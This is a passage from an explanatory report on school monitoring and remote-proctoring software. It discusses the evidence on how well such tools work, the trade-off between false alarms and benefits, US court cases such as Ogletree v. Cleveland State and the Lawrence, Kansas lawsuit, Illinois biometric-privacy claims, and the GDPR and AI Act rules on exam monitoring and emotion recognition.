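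A study by researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Bark, another monitoring company, used more careful methods but did not measure suicides or suicide attempts either. Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, compared 227 students who had triggered a severe suicide or self-harm alert with 1,135 similar students who hadn't. The odds of a severe alert were about 79 times as high for students with at least five kinds of earlier warning sign, such as content about depression, bullying or drugs, as for students with none.

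Bark's software detected both the warning signs and the severe alerts, so a student whose writing style tends to trigger the software would have more of both, whatever their real risk. Reviewers checked the severe alerts, which helps, but the researchers didn't compare them with hospital or death records. The researchers also report that Bark's severe alerts are more than 95 percent accurate. Accuracy can mean the share of all messages classified correctly. Very few messages concern suicide, so software that never sent an alert would score above 95 percent on that measure.

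Independent reviewers have found little evidence on whether student monitoring systems work. In 2021 the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, said no independent research had established that these systems can accurately identify students in crisis, according to *Privacy Group Cautions Schools on Technology That Flags Children at Risk* (Herold, 2021). A 2023 report by RAND, a policy research institute, found only "scant evidence" of benefits and equally little of risks. A journal reprinted it as *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024). School staff and health care providers did tell the RAND researchers of cases in which the tools had worked, K-12 Dive reported. In 2025 O'Daffer and colleagues still found little research on whether monitoring helps students.

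Evidence on violence is just as limited. O'Daffer and colleagues cite studies suggesting that guards, cameras and metal detectors don't prevent violence in schools, but those measures work so differently from Gaggle that the results may not apply to it. Monitoring may still have an effect, but a district paying for Gaggle is relying on anecdotes and the vendor's own count.

### What students stop writing

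Monitoring may also discourage students from looking for help. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, stopped searching for anything personal, including questions about her period, on her school laptop after she learned about Gaggle. "I was too scared to be curious," she told the reporters. The Vancouver counselor said that students find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged. This could make the software less sensitive over time, because the students with the most to hide are the most likely to move to another device, though students whose only computer belongs to the school can't do this.

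The risks are different for gay and transgender students, who may look online for support they can't get at home. Vancouver's screenshots potentially revealed the sexual orientation or gender identity of at least six students to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. Most staff in Durham's pilot had found Gaggle helpful, but the board voted in 2023 to stop using it.

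Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often monitoring software outs LGBTQ students. Jackson (2026), in *Your Kids Are Being Watched*, writes that 29 to 30 percent of LGBTQ students in monitored schools reported that the software had outed them. Such a figure depends heavily on how the question is worded, because if a survey asks whether this has happened to students "or someone they know", a whole class may report the same incident. RAND researchers, in an essay in Time, cite a 2023 study that found monitoring programs consistently flag content about race, gender and sexual orientation. They add that vendors disclose too little about how alerts arise for outsiders to check them for bias.

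O'Daffer and colleagues cite surveys in which most parents, teachers and administrators supported monitoring as a way to detect danger, while students had mixed views. But parents can support monitoring in general without knowing what their own school does. Zoe's father didn't know for years that Owasso used Gaggle, and when he asked if she could use her own laptop instead, the district refused.

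### How many false alarms are worth accepting

A school can work out roughly how often alerts must be right to justify a response. Let *p* be the share of alerts that concern a real emergency, *B* the benefit of responding to one, and *C* the harm of responding to a false alarm. On average, responding does more good than harm if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

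The same alert can justify a conversation but not an arrest, as a calculation with invented values shows. If a false alarm leads to a short, friendly talk with a counselor, and responding to a real emergency does 1,000 times as much good as an unnecessary talk does harm, the school should respond even if only one alert in 1,000 is real. Lawrence's officials saw a real issue in about a third of theirs. But if the school sends the police, and a needless police visit does 100 times as much harm as a needless talk, at least one alert in 11 has to be real. The same reasoning explains why an error rate that is tolerable for these alerts would be unacceptable in the bar exam, where an accusation could delay an innocent person's career and a correct flag prevented no deaths.

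The benefit in this formula is what the response achieves, not the value of the life at risk. An alert adds little if a friend has already told a counselor or if the school has nobody to help. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, said that without enough counselors, "issuing more alerts is not actually going to improve suicide prevention." Some of the harm falls on students who never trigger an alert but stop writing honestly, so a school that counts only the students it contacts will underestimate the harm.

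### The data that would show a benefit

Districts could start by recording what happens after each alert. Colorado does this for Safe2Tell, a state tip line that students and others can use to report safety concerns. Safe2Tell received 3,099 reports in April 2026, 295 of them about suicide (Safe2Tell, 2026). It lists 1,215 parent notifications, 572 cases that led to counseling and 360 welfare checks. Over the whole school year, 97.6 percent of its reports were in good faith, according to The Pagosa Springs Sun's *Safe2Tell sets record with nearly 98 percent of reports submitted* (2026). That figure can't be compared with Lawrence's nonissue rate, because a well-meaning tip can still be wrong. The outcomes also show what adults did, not whether students were safer afterward. They are still more informative than Gaggle's annual report, which counts emergency calls but not what schools did about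 them.

Schools also need to know what the software misses. Before the district signs a contract, staff could type messages from fictional students in crisis into test accounts, along with harmless essays on violent subjects, and see which ones produce an alert. This would measure sensitivity and specificity on these examples, though invented messages may be easier to recognize than real ones.

To find out whether monitoring saves lives, researchers would have to compare similar districts with and without it. They could randomly assign districts to start in different years, so that every district that wanted the software eventually got it. Deaths alone would be too rare to show an effect in an ordinary study. If six students in 100,000 died by suicide each year and monitoring prevented a fifth of those deaths, a study would need almost six million student-years in each group for an 80 percent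 chance of detecting the difference. Emergency room visits for self-harm are more common. If there were 300 visits per 100,000 students each year, a study would need about 120,000 student-years in each group to have the same chance of detecting a one-fifth drop, or somewhat more because students in the same district tend to resemble each other. Researchers should also count arrests, suspensions and involuntary examinations, and ask students whether they still look for help online.

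Some districts in such a study could spend the money on staff instead. Vancouver's latest contract with Gaggle costs $328,036 for three school years, which is about the cost of one more counselor.

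## US lawsuits over student privacy: Cleveland State, Lawrence and Illinois

Few US laws specifically address monitoring software, so students have sued under broader ones. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, including public universities and school districts. The First Amendment protects speech and the press from interference by the same bodies. State open records laws can force public bodies to hand over documents, and an Illinois law on biometric data lets people sue private companies that scan their faces without permission. None of these laws explicitly requires monitoring to work, but the judge in a case against Cleveland State University in Ohio looked for evidence that it did.

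### The room scan at Cleveland State

In January 2021, Aaron Ogletree, a chemistry student, objected to a line in the syllabus that let proctors ask students to show their surroundings, and the professor removed it three days later. On February 17, about two hours before a remote test at 12:30 p.m., the university's testing office emailed him that a proctor would check his surroundings after all. He replied that confidential tax documents were lying around his work area and that he didn't have time to secure them. When the test began, the proctor asked him to scan his bedroom, and he did.

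The scan lasted less than a minute, and the proctor said she saw no tax documents. But other students taking the test could see the scan, and the university's vendor kept the recording. Ogletree lived with his mother and two siblings and said his bedroom was the only suitable place for a test. He also said health problems kept him off campus during the pandemic.

Cleveland State had no written policy requiring room scans. Instructors decided how to proctor their exams, but the recorded instructions in both Respondus and Honorlock told students to do a scan. Ogletree's test had a human proctor, who assumed she had to request a scan unless the professor said otherwise.

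### Why the judge called it a search

In August 2022, Judge J. Philip Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio ruled for Ogletree in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022). He first had to decide whether the room scan was a search. Under the Supreme Court's test, the government conducts a search when it violates an expectation of privacy that the person has and that society recognizes as reasonable. The test applied because Cleveland State is a public institution, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Federal Court deems university's use of room scans within the home unconstitutional*. A student at a private university normally could not bring this claim.

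The university argued that students could not reasonably expect privacy from room scans because the scans were standard in the industry and no other student had objected. It cited a case in which the Supreme Court allowed police to look at marijuana plants from an aircraft because flights over private land were common. Calabrese replied that a room scan shows what is behind walls, which nobody outside could see without an invitation or a warrant. He added that although cameras are common, people aren't entitled to use them to look into a stranger's bedroom.

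Cleveland State had a better argument in *Wyman v. James* (1971), where the Supreme Court held that a caseworker's visit to a welfare recipient's home was not a search, because the recipient could refuse and lose only the benefit. The university argued that a student could also refuse a room scan, and that losing credit for an exam is less serious than losing welfare. Calabrese thought *Wyman* applied to a narrow set of cases in which every recipient of a benefit faces the same limited condition. Cleveland State's scans varied with the proctor and professor, and it was unclear what would happen to a student who refused. A university with a uniform written rule might therefore have a stronger defense.

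### Privacy against exam integrity

The Fourth Amendment prohibits only unreasonable searches, so Calabrese still had to weigh the two sides' interests. Ogletree wanted him to use the standard from *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), which covers searches by school officials who suspect a student of breaking a rule. But the proctor did not suspect Ogletree of anything. Courts allow some searches without suspicion when the government has a "special need" beyond ordinary law enforcement. They consider the privacy interest, the character of the intrusion, the importance of the government's concern, and how effectively the search addresses it.

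Ogletree's privacy interest was strong because the scan showed his home. The Supreme Court has approved drug tests of schoolchildren without individual suspicion, but it relied on schools' responsibility for minors, and Ogletree was an adult. The scan was brief and he controlled the camera, but he had little notice and few alternatives, and his classmates could watch. Both sides agreed that the university had a legitimate interest in preventing cheating.

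Ogletree argued that room scans were ineffective because students could leave a phone or notes in another room, and the university didn't require them to stay on camera for the whole test. He added that proctoring software could protect the exam without a scan. Cleveland State, which used both Respondus and Honorlock, replied that these programs were not effective substitutes for scans in detecting and deterring cheating, and were sometimes inappropriate for students with disabilities.

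Calabrese found that the university had offered little evidence for room scans beyond a possible deterrent effect, and that its occasional use of them could not show that they were "truly, and uniquely, effective" at protecting exams. The experiments on exam scores would not have helped the university meet this demanding standard, because none measured the effect of a room scan separately from the rest of the proctoring.

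### An injunction for one student

In December 2022 Calabrese issued an amended opinion with a permanent injunction that barred Cleveland State from making Ogletree scan his room unless it offered him a reasonable alternative or got his express consent. The university had already exempted him from scans until the case ended and said he needed nothing more. Calabrese disagreed, writing that Ogletree's rights "do not depend on the grace of Cleveland State."

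Ogletree had asked for an order protecting every student. Calabrese refused because no other student had complained and some might have consented. He also could not award damages, because Cleveland State is a state university and the Eleventh Amendment generally protects states from suits for money in federal court.

The university appealed and Ogletree filed a cross-appeal. PacerMonitor, a service that tracks court records, lists the appeal as terminated on December 4, 2023. Benne, in *The Constitution and Online Exams*, writes that a court vacated the decision, canceling its legal effect, for procedural reasons. The reason was probably mootness, the rule that federal courts can decide only live disputes. The injunction protected only Ogletree, as a student, so it would have had no purpose once he left the university.

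The same appeals court, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, had followed that reasoning in *Fialka-Feldman v. Oakland Univ. Bd. of Tr* (2011). A student with cognitive disabilities had won an order giving him university housing, but he finished his program during the appeal. The judges therefore dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the order. They left in place $101,676 in attorney fees, which the university had not appealed.

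The Ogletree decision has been vacated and no longer binds anyone. Even while it was in force, it did not bind judges in other cases, because only appeals courts set precedent that lower courts must follow. Lawyers can still cite its reasoning if they disclose that it was vacated, and another judge may find it persuasive. Many descriptions of the case leave out how it ended. *T.L.O. Goes Home* (2024) appeared four months after the appeal closed, but its abstract describes the ruling without mentioning that it was vacated. The paper's argument that the Supreme Court's older school-search tests fit remote searches badly does not depend on the ruling.

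### What universities changed

Some universities had treated the August 2022 ruling as binding. Kent State, also in Ohio, disabled room scans in Proctorio and ProctorU and banned the equivalent function in Respondus Monitor, according to The Kent Stater's *Kent State changes remote testing policy in response to federal ruling*. In *Room Scanning During Remote Testing Ruled Unconstitutional*, the University of Vermont told its instructors that they must stop using room scans, although an Ohio trial judge has no authority over it. In practice, the ruling therefore protected far more students than the one named in the injunction, at least until universities reconsidered.

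Cleveland State University kept its room scans but changed the conditions. It tells students in a notice that anyone who chooses to take an exam at home consents to a scan. Those who object can take it at the university's testing office, a library or a community testing center, but they have to find a place themselves, and most places require at least 48 hours' notice. Other students can no longer see the scan.

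These changes address several of Calabrese's criticisms, but he declined to rule on the changes because neither side had presented evidence about how they worked. They would have done little for Ogletree, who said he couldn't safely go to a testing center, because a student in that position has little choice but to take the exam at home.

### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former students sued the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, in August 2025 over its use of Gaggle. School officials had dismissed most of Gaggle's alerts as nonissues. The students argue that scanning every student's files without suspicion is an unreasonable search and interferes with student journalism. A reporter's notes may include confidential interviews, and an alert can expose those notes to the administrators the newspaper is covering.

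Before the lawsuit, editors of The Budget, the Lawrence High School newspaper, negotiated with administrators for months, according to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026). The administrators agreed to exempt student journalists from the monitoring, but the students allege that the district never honored the exemption.

In fall 2025 the district replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, without an announcement or a school board vote. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports that the public learned of the change only when the district's lawyers argued that the case should be dismissed because the students no longer had grounds for complaint once Gaggle was gone.

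Judge Kathryn Vratil rejected that argument in April 2026. She wrote that, apart from changing vendors, the defendants "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior." The students object to a kind of search, and the new software has nearly identical capabilities. A ruling for the district would have let any school defeat such a lawsuit by switching vendors each time students sued.

The district won other parts of the ruling. Vratil dismissed the claims of students who had graduated, because the district no longer monitored them. She removed the school board as a defendant because it is not legally separate from the district. Two high school administrators also left the case. The district had argued that they had qualified immunity, which protects public employees from liability unless they violate clearly established rights.

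The district also defends the monitoring itself, saying it needs such software to keep students safe and to comply with laws such as the Children's Internet Protection Act, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026). The federal act requires schools that receive certain internet subsidies to filter harmful images and monitor minors' online activity, but it expressly doesn't require tracking the internet use of identifiable students. It gives the district a reason to supervise students online, but doesn't clearly require software that reads their private documents.

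If the court weighs the Fourth Amendment claim as Calabrese did, some factors will favor the district more than they favored Cleveland State. Most high school students are minors, the district provides the accounts, and preventing a suicide is more urgent than preventing cheating on a chemistry test. The students can answer that the scanning continues at home and at night, and that it covers everything they write, while Cleveland State scanned one room for a few seconds. The court would also consider how well the search works, so the dismissed alerts could become evidence.

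Schneider reported on September 30 that a jury trial was scheduled for January 2027. According to the Journal-World, it is set to start on January 4 and expected to last eight to ten days. So far, Vratil has ruled on who can sue and whether the case continues, but not on whether the scanning is constitutional.

### The fight over records

The Lawrence students have had more success with the Kansas Open Records Act. Student journalists requested contracts and internal messages to learn when, why and how the district had switched to ManagedMethods. By November 2025 the district had not properly answered requests from October, so the students added the matter to their lawsuit. In her April ruling, Vratil ordered the district to respond by the end of that week and found that it could not use the lawsuit as an excuse to withhold public records.

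At a hearing later that month, Superintendent Jeanice Swift blamed the delay on student privacy, the unusual breadth of the requests and uncertainty about the lawsuit. These are reasonable concerns for a district that holds children's data, but Vratil pointed out in June that the law lets an agency redact sensitive details or claim that a request is unreasonably burdensome, and the district had taken months to justify its concerns. She called its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing" and found evidence that officials had been managing public perception.

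Vratil ordered the district to keep releasing records and to file weekly progress reports from June 12. In July she ordered it to pay more than $113,000 in legal fees and costs from the records dispute (Kansas Press Association, *Judge rules Lawrence school district must pay $113K in attorney fees*, 2026). The payment doesn't compensate the students for being monitored.

A records request can fail even when expert lawyers back it. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which litigates over free speech, sued a Texas school district for records about its monitoring of students and lost in March 2026. Each state has its own records law, so the Kansas ruling does not give families in other states the same right to documents.

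### Illinois and the price of a face scan

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, covers identifiers including fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry. Before collecting them, a private organization must tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. A person can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that plaintiffs need not show any harm beyond the violation itself. They therefore avoid the problem that defeated Robin Pocornie in Amsterdam, who had to prove what the software did to her and could not.

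At first, students sued both their universities and the vendors. In 2022 federal judges dismissed claims against Northwestern, Bradley and DePaul because the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act exempts financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. The Federal Trade Commission treats universities as financial institutions under that federal law because they lend money to students and administer federal aid. The Illinois exemption applies to the whole institution, not just its financial records, so it also covers exam videos.

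The act doesn't apply to state and local government agencies either. A student at a public university in Illinois therefore can't sue the university under the act, but can bring a constitutional claim. A student at DePaul, a private university, can't bring either claim against the university and can sue only the vendor.

Vendors have been easier to sue. Respondus agreed to pay $6.25 million to settle claims by Illinois students over Respondus Monitor. That would cover the act's minimum of $1,000 each for 6,250 people before lawyers' fees, so members of a larger group would each get less than the minimum. The settlement left open whether software that detects a face without identifying the person collects face geometry. A vendor would find it harder to deny doing so if its product flags a "different person in frame."

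Even a complete victory under the act would not show whether the software is accurate. A vendor can comply by publishing a policy and collecting signatures, even if its software misses darker faces far more often than lighter ones. If it fails to collect the signatures, it can owe millions however accurate the software is.

### What students received, and why accuracy rarely came up

| Legal route | Case | Result for students |
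|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Ogletree against Cleveland State | Injunction for one student, later vacated |
| First and Fourth Amendments | Lawrence students against their district | Trial scheduled for January 2027 |
| State records law | Lawrence students against their district | Documents and more than $113,000 in legal costs |
| State records law | Knight Institute against a Texas district | Loss |
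| Illinois biometric law | Students against three private universities | Dismissal |
| Illinois biometric law | Students against Respondus | $6.25 million settlement |

Mootness is a particular problem for students because they graduate. By April 2024, the Budget's editors were publicly disputing the use of Gaggle. A sophomore then would have graduated before the January 2027 trial and lost the right to seek an order against the monitoring. A school can also end a case by accommodating the one person who complains. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (2026) dismissed a father's challenge to an elementary school's policy of having parents supply laptops, mainly because the school had given his daughter one for free. The judge therefore did not need to decide whether the policy was lawful for other families.

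A student who claims damages can continue a lawsuit after graduating, because the harm has already happened. The US Supreme Court held in *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021) that a claim for even a symbolic sum is enough. But the Eleventh Amendment blocks such claims against a state university like Cleveland State. A student can sue individual officials instead, though they may claim qualified immunity because no earlier case clearly established the right. When courts vacate decisions like Ogletree's, they remove rulings that might have helped establish it. School districts usually don't share the state's immunity, so their students have a better chance of claiming damages.

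Consent can end a case even earlier, because a search that a person freely agrees to is generally lawful and the judge doesn't have to ask how well it works. Ogletree complied with the proctor's request, which Benne thinks might have counted as consent, but Calabrese never analyzed the question. Benne argues that future courts should consider the unequal power of teachers and students and require proof that the student knew they could refuse. At Cleveland State, even the proctor didn't know of a policy on refusals, and she testified that she would have let the student take the test anyway and then told the professor.

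## European rules on exam monitoring and emotion recognition

In the European Union, a university needs a legal justification before it records an exam, whereas Cleveland State had to justify its room scan only after a student sued. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers public and private universities, and national authorities can investigate and fine them. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds rules about the software itself, but its main duties for exam software don't apply until December 2027.

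### Which legal basis a university can claim

The GDPR has six legal bases for handling personal data, and the three that matter most for exams are consent, a task in the public interest, and the university's legitimate interests. *From data subjects to data suspects* (Giannopoulou, Ducato and colleagues, 2023) compares proctoring decisions from six countries. Most accepted the public-interest basis, because universities exist to teach, hold exams and award valid degrees. Iceland's authority accepted legitimate interests instead. A Dutch court ruled that the University of Amsterdam could not rely on legitimate interests because the university is a government body, according to *Court Decision on Remote Proctoring in the Netherlands*, a legal alert from ATP, a trade association for test publishers.

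Consent is the weakest legal basis because it is valid only if people give it freely. A student who must accept recording to take a required exam has little choice, and Portugal's data protection authority found that a university there had in effect imposed consent. "You can't switch your university," Paul Tang, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, told Times Higher Education.

An alternative exam can give students more of a choice, but only if they are able to use it. The Icelandic university offered rooms on campus, but the student who complained said he couldn't go because his spouse was a suspected Covid contact.

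A university that relies on public interest or legitimate interests as its legal basis may process only the data it needs for its purpose. Most disputes have therefore been about whether a particular kind of monitoring was necessary and proportionate. The university has to answer that question even when the vendor designed the monitoring. Portugal's data protection authority added that a vendor is itself responsible for student data it uses to improve its product.

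### Biometric data and automated decisions

The GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Video of a face becomes biometric data only when software extracts features that allow or confirm identification. Authorities have disagreed about software that analyzes a student's face and movements for suspicious behavior but leaves the identity check to staff.

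Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Where such a decision is allowed, the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Universities normally leave the final decision to a person, and Italy's authority accepted that this put Bocconi's system outside Article 22. Portugal's authority doubted that a teacher's involvement was enough. The teachers had no instructions and didn't know how the software generated its flags, so they had little basis for rejecting one. Duolingo's experiment, in which trained proctors accepted half of the fake alerts, supports that concern.

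In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organization relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply if a university opened misconduct cases mainly because of a vendor's suspicion score.

### The University of Amsterdam case

In June 2020 the University of Amsterdam's central student council went to court to stop the university from using Proctorio. The council lost nine days later and lost again on appeal in June 2021. *Annotatie bij Hof Amsterdam 1 juni 2021* (Eskens, 2021) reproduces much of the appeal ruling and criticizes it.

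The university argued that it couldn't replace exams testing factual knowledge with essays or open-book exams, and that students could easily share answers over WhatsApp. The students suggested an honor code, stricter time limits, different questions for each student, or live supervision over Zoom. The judges said the students hadn't shown that a workable, sufficiently cheat-resistant alternative existed for every kind of exam. They also rejected occasional or partly blurred recording because it would make cheating harder to confirm afterward.

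The students had evidence that the software prompted for a full room scan in one exam. The court treated this as an isolated incident and accepted that the university now required only a scan of the desk. It found the ban on restroom breaks inconvenient but necessary, and noted that exams on campus had the same rule.

Eskens, a law lecturer at VU Amsterdam, thinks the court too easily equated a person watching an exam hall with software that continuously records a private room. She also points out that the university's argument applies only to exams that test memorized knowledge, and that such exams should be rare after the first year. But she considers several of the students' privacy arguments weak, because the students described what Proctorio might do without showing that it did so.

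The university argued that supervision was necessary because students could easily cheat without it, and did not rely on how many cheaters Proctorio caught. The Twente researchers had to stage an exam to measure that, which a student council preparing for an urgent hearing could hardly have done. The ruling was also provisional and tied to the pandemic. The judges said the debate would be entirely different once online exams were no longer necessary.

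### Bocconi and the other national decisions

Three months later, Italy's data protection authority reached nearly the opposite result. After a student complained, it fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 over its use of Respondus. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, the software recorded video and took snapshots at random intervals.

The authority found that the software converted students' faces into biometric templates, and that no Italian law allowed this for exams. It also treated the flags as profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's behavior, which in its view needed a specific legal provision too. Bocconi hadn't properly assessed whether the monitoring was necessary, told students enough about it, or shown that data sent to the United States was adequately protected. The university had initially planned to keep the data for five years.

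Constructor's *How to Run Exam Monitoring in Italy Without Getting Fined* (2026) says the fine was later reduced to €150,000, but Constructor sells proctoring software and doesn't cite a ruling. Italy's highest court has since addressed the biometric question in a case about university exams. According to the summary published as Corte di Cassazione's *Riservatezza* (2024), software processes biometric data, even with a human check at the end, if it analyzes a person's features or behavior, highlights anomalies, and produces a video or photograph that allows or confirms identification.

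The Danish and Portuguese cases show what can make exam monitoring lawful or unlawful. The Danish university recorded a single exam in which all students had to reach the same answer and didn't have to explain how they got it. It picked the least intrusive program it could find, deleted the data after 21 days and sent students a clear letter. The Portuguese university used software that scored behavior, but it hadn't assessed whether it needed the scores and couldn't explain how the software calculated them.

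| University | Monitoring | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Recording with automated flags | Allowed | Students didn't prove that an alternative would work |
| Bocconi, Italy | Recording with automated flags | Fined | No law allowed the biometric processing |
| Portuguese university | Automated behavior scores | Unlawful | No assessment of necessity, opaque scores |
| Danish university | Recording only | Lawful | One exam, short storage, clear information |

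Proctorio also flags behavior automatically, so the type of software doesn't explain the Amsterdam result. Giannopoulou and colleagues attribute the result to the students' lack of evidence. A data protection authority can demand a university's internal assessment and look for gaps, but the Amsterdam students had to build the case themselves. The GDPR requires the organization using the data to show that it complies, so the Italian and Portuguese approach seems closer to the law.

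Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, fined another university over biometric data in January 2026. MLex's *Italian university receives €50,000 fine for data protection violation* (2026) reports that eCampus, an online university, had used face recognition to check attendance. According to the complaint summarized in the authority's decision (Garante Privacy, 2026), eCampus asked for consent but told participants they could not take the course without giving it.

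### What the AI Act requires of exam software

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III, which lists these uses, includes AI intended for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests." That describes automated proctoring well, but probably not a simple locked browser or a person watching students through a webcam.

A system that doesn't profile people is exempt from the high-risk category if it only prepares material for a human decision and poses no significant risk. Proctoring companies often say their software only prepares such material, but the Italian authority has already classed exam flags as profiling.

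The Act calls the vendor the "provider" and the university the "deployer." Their main duties are:

| Duty | Who is responsible | What it means for exam software |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Vendor | Identify foreseeable harms and test the system against measures chosen in advance |
| Data quality | Vendor | Use data that represents the intended users and setting, and check it for bias |
| Records | Both | The software logs its operation, and both keep the logs they control for at least six months |
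| Human oversight | Both | The vendor makes the output possible to interpret and override, and the university assigns trained staff |
| Accuracy | Vendor | Reach an "appropriate" level and declare it in the instructions |
| Information | University | Tell students about the system and explain its role in a seriously harmful decision |

Public universities, and private ones providing a public service, must also assess the effects on students' fundamental rights before first using the system.

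### What applies in December 2026

Students can't yet rely on most of these duties. The original law would have applied them to exam software from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in late July 2026 and delayed them. The new date for systems listed in Annex III is December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that the delay covers education.

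According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections contain the classification rules and nearly all the duties in the table. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so a student who claimed it now would probably be told that the classification doesn't apply yet.

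The ban on inferring emotions has applied since February 2025. AKOS lists two further bans that took effect on December 2, 2026, but these cover AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, not exams. The GDPR still applies during the delay.

### The ban on reading students' emotions

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing pattern. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret "safety" as protecting life and health, so a university couldn't use the exception to monitor students for nervousness as a sign of cheating.

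The scientific objection is that facial movements are an unreliable guide to feelings. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a research review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But expressions vary a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals. The same expression can also accompany different emotions, and someone may scowl because they are concentrating.

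Software can therefore detect a scowl perfectly and still be wrong about the emotion. As a hypothetical example, suppose a student is angry 2 percent of the time, and scowls during 30 percent of angry moments and 10 percent of other moments. Only about 6 percent of the scowls would occur when the student was angry. A better camera wouldn't help, because the error comes from inferring the feeling from the expression.

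Schools have used or planned to use emotion recognition on students. In 2018 a high school in Hangzhou, China, used cameras that scanned the class every 30 seconds and classified expressions into categories such as happy, angry and surprised. Schools in Hong Kong have used 4 Little Trees, which estimates children's emotions through a webcam as they study. In 2017 a Paris business school announced plans for Nestor, software that analyzed eye movements and expressions during online classes to detect when students stopped paying attention.

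Attention is a harder case than anger, because it isn't clearly an emotion. The Commission's guidelines list using emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention as an example of a prohibited practice, but the guidelines aren't binding. A company could try to avoid the ban by reporting only that a student's head is down and leaving the teacher to conclude that the student is bored.

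Most exam proctoring is outside the ban. The guidelines allow eye tracking used to detect unauthorized material, as long as it doesn't infer emotions such as anxiety. The ban doesn't cover software such as Gaggle that detects signs of despair in students' writing, because text isn't biometric data.

### Would these duties have exposed earlier failures?

The Act lets vendors of exam software check their own compliance without an outside body. It sets no minimum sensitivity or maximum false positive rate and doesn't specify which measure of accuracy to use. A vendor could try to comply with a figure like Talview's, which measures only agreement with other detectors. A test like Twente's would be a good way to comply, but the law doesn't clearly require one.

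The rules on bias are more promising. A vendor would have to consider the conditions in which people use the software, so tests on evenly lit portraits shouldn't be enough for a product used in dim bedrooms. Companies have also said they lack data on students' race. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus extends the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias, which should weaken that excuse. Vendors could still test face detection without testing the flags that result from it.

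Better records might have revealed sooner that universities reviewed so few of ProctorU's flagged sessions. The Act also requires vendors to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Duolingo measured how often reviewers uphold false flags, but the Act doesn't require anyone to do this.

The university would see the declared accuracy in the vendor's instructions and, where appropriate, results for particular groups. Regulators could ask for the full technical file. The 2024 text also requires vendors to enter their instructions in a public EU database, so students might be able to look up an accuracy figure for the first time. That would improve on Pocornie's case, in which the vendor's study stayed confidential.

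A student harmed by a decision could demand an explanation of the software's role and the main reasons for the decision. An explanation would have done little to help the student at Broward College, who already knew why Honorlock had flagged her but needed evidence to respond. The GDPR helps more because it lets students request a copy of their personal data, which can include the recording and the flags. But the university normally has a month to respond, which could be too late for a deadline like the 10 days California's bar candidates had to answer their notices.

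### Too weak or too heavy?

Critics can argue that the rules are too weak, citing the delay and vendors' control over testing. The Act's transition rule exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor could therefore sell an old product to private universities for years. The high-risk category refers to tests in educational institutions, so it may not cover a bar exam run by a licensing body. It also covers monitoring only during tests, not the year-round scanning of school accounts.

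Giannopoulou and colleagues identify gaps in other laws too. Proctoring can disadvantage students who care for a relative or can't afford a quiet room, and discrimination law may not protect them on those grounds. Group lawsuits have had little success. In Germany, a student and a digital rights organization asked for an urgent order against storing exam recordings, but the court refused on procedural grounds without deciding whether the storage was lawful.

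Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite complaint. She argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus only postponed the problem instead of fixing it. She writes about the Act in general, but her objection has some force for proctoring. Small vendors may struggle with the paperwork more than large ones. Universities may also switch to live human proctors, who are largely outside the Act, although results from Caveon's secret shoppers suggest that people miss most cheating too.

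Showing that a system's false positive rate is below 1 percent could take only a few hundred sessions with honest students, which is few for a company that supervises millions of exams. The Act could require that figure and the corresponding error rate for known cheaters, while asking for less documentation. Under the current text, a vendor could produce all the required documents without publishing either figure.

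## Vendors in court: Meazure Learning and Proctorio

A customer can sue a proctoring company over its promises for breach of contract or fraud, as the State Bar of California did in 2025 against ProctorU, which by then did business as Meazure Learning. In 2021, the company had stopped selling software flags that no person had reviewed. The dispute was mostly about software crashes rather than false accusations of cheating, but it left an unusually detailed record of how a licensing body tried to check a vendor's claims.

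### How California bought a remote exam

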